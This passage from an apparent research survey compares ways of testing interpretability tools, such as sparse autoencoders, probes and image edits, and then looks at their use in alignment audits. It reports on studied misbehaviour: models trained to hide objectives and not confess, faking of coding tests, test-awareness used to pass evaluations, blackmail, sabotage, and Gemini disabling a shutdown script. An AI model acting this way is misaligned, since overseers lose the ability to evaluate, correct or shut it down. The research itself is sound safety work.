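- The feature monosemanticity score, which trains a predictor to relate latents to attributes, barely moved on birds, though it did on scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together before the SAE remain so afterward, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

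Random projections tend to preserve distances, which makes the CKNNA result less surprising. The other two metrics rate individual latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't designed to be averaged over a whole SAE. In their language model control, Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the SAE, whereas here the image model stayed trained. TAPAScore can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, but this doesn't establish that it can distinguish between what an image model learned and what was already in the pictures.

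Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but did worse on edit tests. With TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the matching score mostly rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, even after the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE. The edit-based TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the two scores diverged in a similar way at larger sizes for three of the four designs. Some of the extra matches may be coincidences, which an edit reveals.

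The declines were milder with DINOv2, and one design, Matryoshka, responded best to bird edits at the largest dictionary sizes. Some of the SAEs trained on bird images also reconstructed new images less well as their dictionaries grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Their advice to use moderately sized dictionaries may therefore apply mainly to small datasets. The largest dictionary they tried had 4,096 latents, far fewer than many in use.

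Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the edit was not supposed to change. The latents matched to those attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on scenes. The rate on birds is a lot for an edit meant to change a single attribute, although they call this low. Some of the switching may come from latents that several attributes share.

### Collages of known objects

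Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, avoided edits by composing their own pictures. They made twelve datasets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four different objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. They ran the collages through a trained image model and gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were kinds of object. If $y_j$ records whether object $j$ is present and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, the score for the object is

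$$\text{accuracy}_j=\max_{i,\lambda}\;P\big[(z_i>\lambda)=y_j\big]$$

This is how often the best single latent, with the best threshold $\lambda$, correctly indicates whether the object is there.

Over four image models, standard SAEs averaged between 0.80 and 0.83, while archetypal SAEs, the paper's own design, averaged between 0.95 and 0.96. Each direction in an archetypal SAE has to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of the centers of clusters of activations. Fel and colleagues introduced this constraint so that repeated training runs would produce similar directions. On DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for a slightly relaxed archetypal version.

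A latent can get a high accuracy score without detecting anything. If the threshold is above every activation, the latent is counted as correct whenever the object is absent, which gives an average accuracy of 5/9 (0.56) for a set of 9 objects and 16/20 (0.80) for a set of 20. A score of 0.82 could therefore be close to useless on the largest sets, while 0.95 is well above this baseline on all of them, so the archetypal design's advantage is larger than it appears from the raw scores.

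The collages are also easier than real data. Klotz and colleagues object that the collages lack the visual richness needed to evaluate larger SAEs. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a real network.

In a second benchmark, Fel and colleagues used the last layer of a classifier as the known answer. That layer has one direction for each class, and the classifier certainly uses those directions. They measured how closely the nearest direction in the dictionary matched each class direction, with 1 as a perfect match. On the image model ConvNeXt, a TopK SAE averaged about 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 latents. The relaxed archetypal version reached 0.56 at the largest size. This test covers only the final step of the computation, and it works equally well on language models, because their unembedding also has a known direction for every token.

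### Suppressing feathers and sand

Labels and edits test whether a property activates a latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the latent in turn affects the output. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on CLIP and DINOv2, then trained simple classifiers on the models' final outputs.

Reducing a latent for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers turned a tropical kingbird into a gray kingbird, and suppressing one for a black necklace turned a Canada warbler into a Wilson's warbler. In another test, a classifier labeled every region of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" latent changed the sandy regions to earth or water and left the others mostly unchanged. Suppressing a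 "car" latent also removed a van.

The bird results are more convincing than a general loss of accuracy would be, because a field guide gives the expected wrong answer in advance. But Stevens and colleagues present selected examples, and don't report how often such an intervention produces the expected species or what suppressing a random latent does. They also trained the classifiers, so the results show that CLIP's activations contain usable information about blue feathers, but not that CLIP relies on it to match pictures with captions.

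*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small study of an aircraft classifier, includes the missing controls. For each of eight latents, Sharma blurs the image patch that activates the latent and compares the effect with blurring a random patch. Sharma then sets the latent to zero and compares the effect with zeroing a random latent and with passing the activations through the SAE without editing any latent. The last comparison is necessary because the SAE's reconstruction errors can alter a prediction by themselves. Sharma chose the eight latents because they were visually interpretable, so they may not be typical.

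### What labels and edits miss

Human labels describe the picture, and a network may ignore much of what people see in it. A latent that matches "striped belly" and responds correctly to edits tracks striped bellies, but the network might not use that information. Conversely, Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple patterns that the model uses but that a list of bird attributes doesn't include.

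The labels are also sometimes wrong or oddly defined. For "orange upperparts", three of the four pictures that most activated the matched latents showed birds with orange undersides, which the annotators had correctly marked as lacking the attribute. The latents seem to represent orange plumage regardless of where it is on the bird. For "striped breast", one of the top pictures was clearly striped but mislabeled. A low score can therefore be due to the annotations rather than the SAE.

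Pixel labels can't separate two properties in the same place. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two latents that activate on nearly the same regions of the same pictures, although one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. To tell such latents apart, they raise or lower one inside the image model and decode the altered activations back into a picture.

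In a test of whether these pictures help, an AI model predicted which of two photographs activates a latent more, where guessing scores 50%. On bird photographs, with DINOv3 as the image model, accuracy was 66.3% with the most activating images alone and 68.2% with the reconstructions added. Adding weakly activating images instead raised it to 73.0%, and all three together gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the reconstructions to the most activating images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The reconstructions help modestly with subtle features, but weakly activating photographs help more.

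Edits often change too much or too little. Klotz and colleagues rejected 36% of the scene edits that their automatic check had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. They inspected every scene pair they kept, but not every bird pair. In a blind recheck, they rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that the automatic check had not flagged, so roughly one in ten such pairs is probably faulty. An image generator may also leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see. Passing pictures through the editor without changing any attribute would show how much of the network's response comes from these traces.

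Researchers can look for matching pairs among existing pictures instead, but good matches are rare. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, which also differ in style and stroke width. It pairs the images with the closest embeddings, assuming that close embeddings mean similar pictures. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a separate encoder to score edited pictures from 0, if the edit changes everything, to 1, if it changes very little. One editing method in its comparison reliably changed a classifier's answer about a face, but often by adding masks and textures, so that the picture no longer looked like a real face.

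Some concepts don't correspond to a particular region of an image that someone could label or edit. In CLIP, Stevens and colleagues found a latent that responds to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes, and others that respond to imagery associated with Brazil or Germany. Nobody can outline "accident" in a photograph, and removing it would require redrawing most of the scene. Many of the concepts that matter for alignment, such as deception, are also hard to isolate this way, unlike a visible feature such as a striped belly.

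### Exact swaps in text

In text, replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" changes only that word and requires no image generator. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such swaps to test whether a method can find the part of an activation that represents only one attribute of a city, person or object.

Their example is the continent of a city. They run Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, on "Paris is in the continent of", and replace the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. "Cause" is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes correctly, and "Iso" is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

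| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing would score about 50, as in the editing test for frozen SAEs, so the SAE latents did no better than no intervention. This may be partly because reconstruction errors disturbed the other answers. Huang and colleagues trained their own fairly small SAEs. Alignment search trains on the task, which gave it the same advantage here as in the tests by Mueller and colleagues.

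Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude also changed its longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble separating these pairs of attributes, which suggests that the model itself stores them together. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for this reason. Exact control over the text therefore doesn't give researchers a known answer about how the model organizes its knowledge, and neither do labeled pixels for an image model.

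Swapping one city's name for another also changes several attributes at once, even though the edit to the text is exact. Tokyo differs from Paris in country, language, time zone and much else, and no city is just like Paris but in Asia. With images, an editor can at least try to give the same bird a striped belly. RAVEL separates the attributes by intervening inside the model and then asking about each one in turn. This works because every question has a definite right answer.

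### Where each medium gives the better check

Images are better than text for testing what activates a feature, provided the property is visible. Researchers can outline objects in images and, for simple shapes, draw the stimulus themselves. The curves drawn to test InceptionV1 had an exact angle and radius and needed no annotator or image generator. A few properties of text can be controlled this way, such as the script of a word or the number of characters in a line, but most text features have no equivalent to rotating a curve by ten degrees. Edited photographs are more realistic than drawings, but it is less certain what each edit changed, so a study that uses them should report the share of edits it rejected and how much the attributes it didn't mean to edit changed.

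Text is better than images for testing whether a model uses one piece of information separately from another. The experimenter can keep the rest of the prompt identical, swap activations between two natural inputs, and check the result against a known fact. An image classifier gives only one label per picture, so vision researchers have to add their own classifiers to learn what else has changed, as Stevens and colleagues did.

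Annotated photographs and word swaps are indirect tests of whether a method recovers the mechanism a network uses. Planted trojans or circuits are a better test. For abstract concepts, neither images nor text have reliable ground truth, so researchers rely on the judgment of people or language models.

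## Tests of usefulness on alignment tasks

Labels, edits and planted answers help researchers check whether a method finds what is in a model. In 2025 several groups applied a different standard, that a method should beat simpler alternatives at a task people already care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained their reasons in research notes that year. The team was unsure whether there could be a list of a language model's true features against which to check sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But the team reasoned that if SAEs will one day help people catch a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a task it could describe without mentioning interpretability.

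### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. An SAE probe does the same with the activations of a few SAE latents. They thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

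They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of the harmless test prompts were just instructions to repeat alarming text in capitals. The linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one) of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the test prompts.

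No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on held-out prompts of familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

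Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE did worse than the probe. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, the SAE may have missed the relevant directions, or its latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. The probe was also nearly perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied it. After this result and similar findings elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

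Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those findings in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. SAE probes sometimes did better on a single dataset but did worse on average. The researchers also combined the two kinds of probe, which should help if they make different mistakes, but no combination consistently beat ensembles of ordinary methods. Earlier positive studies had each examined one example in detail, with baselines of varying rigor. A forum post about the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, explains that this approach can mislead, because promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers searched hard for a strong baseline.

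### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other methods on two tasks, using two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts at a time from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write example texts for each. In the detection task, a method has to pick out the texts that contain the concept. In the steering task, it has to make Gemma work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the score is the harmonic mean:

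$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a zero on any of the three makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by filling the answer with the concept and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
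| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both tasks.

The SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labeled texts to choose the latent, so bad labels explain much of the low original score. But a classifier that only counts words, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, so the detection task is too easy to support fine distinctions among the top methods. The steering results are more informative because the differences are large. They also show that a direction can detect a concept well but produce it poorly, since the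 linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced labels written by a language model with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latents and tags and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA but not as well as prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels.

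This is good evidence that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but not that the typical latent does, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches. They value steering as a causal check on a latent's label, since steering with a latent labeled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

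### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and prompts work only for a concept that somebody has already named. Defenders of SAEs argue that the real advantage of SAEs is discovering the unexpected. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) agrees that they are a powerful tool for this, but advises anyone who already knows what to study to build a dataset for it instead. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying false answers came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise admit ignorance, or claim not to know something simple.

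An SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in an early version of their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and all the harmful prompts were instructions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe was trained on data that the SAE had helped to improve. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by searching ordinary text for the passages that most activate a linear probe. It is plausible that SAEs are useful for discovery, but this use needs the same comparison with simpler methods as every other.

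### Searching for a hidden objective

An audit can supply that comparison, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for but the organizers do. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model with the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025), and the Google DeepMind team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

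Other techniques in the study required no access to the model's activations. For example, auditors could have the model write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Interpretability clearly helped some auditors, but four teams are too few to measure how much. A team also can't repeat the audit with different tools, because it already knows the answer.

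Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by replacing the people with an AI agent. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or subtly favoring Russia in policy discussions. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. This made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each tool. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was correct.

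With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 points on the most difficult models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

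SAEs helped little overall, with some exceptions. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAEs, up from 1, because latents for regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. With two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15. In another case, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was faking solutions to coding tests. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it.

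The benchmark may understate what interpretability can do. The SAE tool read activations on 50 general prompts, which might never trigger a behavior that appears only in a narrow context, and a more capable agent might make better use of the hints. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses models with planted biases in clinical settings and scores the relevant information in a tool's output separately from the agent's final answer. Each request to an interpretability tool also uses two of the agent's 15 turns, so the tool has to be more useful than the questions the agent gives up.

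### Assessments before release

Much of the auditing that AI companies describe relies on conversation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, developed for the assessment of Claude 4, that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found 7 of the 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about models that would.

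Interpretability made a clearer difference to the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Google DeepMind's team uses as its main example. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

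This intervention revealed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, but the 8% rate is hard to interpret. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without bringing back behavior such as blackmail, so the rate depends on the choice of direction. An intervention can also cause bad behavior as a side effect, which the Google DeepMind team calls a core difficulty of such work.

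In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic also often uses tools that read activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested three of these tools, an SAE and two that describe activations in ordinary language. They collected unexpected behaviors, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names. They then edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured whether the behavior became more or less common. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether each edit would change the behavior. It did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone, and the result was the same for other predictors and a second target model.

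The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behavior, but the transcript already showed both, and the output contained almost nothing about whether one led to the other. This matters when a system card reports, for example, that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, because readers will find that reassuring only if they infer that the model would otherwise have respected its permissions. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive, and note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could learn from the transcript.

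They also defend the tools by arguing that system cards deal with more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly than a simple mistake. That could be true, but they concede that failing on simple, checkable cases is not an encouraging sign for the harder ones. Amodei had set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and these results suggest the field is still well short of it.

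### The pragmatic position

Neel Nanda and his coauthors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer latents. They could measure their progress precisely but could not say what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They now recommend that each project have a long-term goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and a "proxy task" that researchers can score today. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail.

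For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They first read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

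The team argues that full reverse engineering is still far off, without claiming it is impossible. SAE reconstruction errors persist and networks compensate for ablated parts, while current models already behave in ways worth investigating directly. The team also acknowledges that a proxy task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss real deception.

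In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that choosing projects this way discourages basic science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone promised results within ten years. Another reader replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental work. The objection has some force against a field that works only on proxy tasks, but the team calls for a shift in emphasis and leaves room for exploration, as long as researchers eventually test what they find.

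### Useful without being true

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, criticizes researchers who keep the tools of interpretability but judge success by a chosen practical measure. A method can do well on such a measure even if the explanation behind it is false. As earlier sections described, SAEs with partly random directions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on probing and editing, and ROME could change a fact in layers where causal tracing gave no sign that it was stored. The direction used on Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's behavior, but this doesn't establish that it represents only awareness of being tested.

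*Zoom In* had made the same distinction between useful methods and true statements in 2020. The Google DeepMind team replies that a task can require understanding. Auditors can rarely name a hidden objective by luck, and a researcher who understands a behavior should be able to predict which change to the prompt will stop it. Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of prediction as their test. Their three tools had all helped in earlier audits, which rewarded finding a clue, but the results were different when the test required causal understanding.

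Someone who needs a filter for harmful prompts may not care why it works as long as the prompts stay similar, but the reason matters when conditions change. A probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would have done very well on the early version of Smith and colleagues' data but failed on harmful requests phrased as questions. Tests on unfamiliar data catch some of these errors, but nobody can collect test data from the future models that alignment researchers worry about most.

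### From image models to alignment

The case for applying results from image models to language models is strongest for SAEs, because researchers use the same designs and training losses on image and text activations. A flaw in a loss should therefore appear in both. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that their labeling method works outside text, and images have plenty of human labels to use with it.

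But SAEs can give different results on different networks. Smith and colleagues mention "signs of life" for SAEs in removing concepts from diffusion models, which generate images, whereas similar attempts on language models had gone poorly. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied SAEs to a small network that had learned a simple task by trial and error. Many of the latents were interpretable, but a large number never activated.

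Audits of language models also resemble the search for trojans in image classifiers, and they share a weakness with it because a planted flaw may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an agent that compares a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning, much as researchers looking for trojans compared an altered classifier with a clean one. The agent identified the subject of the training data much better than prompting did, perhaps because narrow training leaves an unusually clear trace. Vision researchers encountered this problem first, and auditors of language models should expect it too.

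Results from image classifiers may not transfer to language models, because a classifier has no conversation to steer, no goals beyond its labels and no way to tell that it is being tested. Even a classifier with a trojan, which is a rule that somebody planted, does nothing to hide it from investigators. Llama 3.3 70B also has about 10,000 times as many weights as InceptionV1. A classifier processes one picture in a single pass, while a language model acting as an agent may produce thousands of tokens and use other software.

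The strongest alternatives to interpretability work on language models but not on image classifiers. An auditor can ask a language model to explain itself, write the start of its answer or read its reasoning. An SAE that finds a flaw in an image model may therefore have been the best tool available, but on a language model it also has to beat a well-chosen prompt, and success on images can't show that it would. Even success on one language task is an uncertain guide to another, since the three tools that helped in audits then failed to improve predictions.

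Failures on image models are more informative than successes. If a method can't find a planted flaw when researchers control the network and can see every trigger, an auditor needs a specific reason to expect it to find a language model's hidden objective. One such reason might be that the method depends on descriptions in words. Without one, a cheap test on images could save the auditor the cost of using the method in an audit.

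Researchers have applied the randomization checks for saliency maps to both images and text, but for ordinary classification tasks. To test transfer to alignment, they would have to plant comparable flaws in an image model and a language model, run the same interpretability methods on both, and see whether the methods rank in the same order. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. A vision transformer would be a sensible place to start because it has the same kinds of layers as a language model, so any difference in the results would be easier to attribute to the task.
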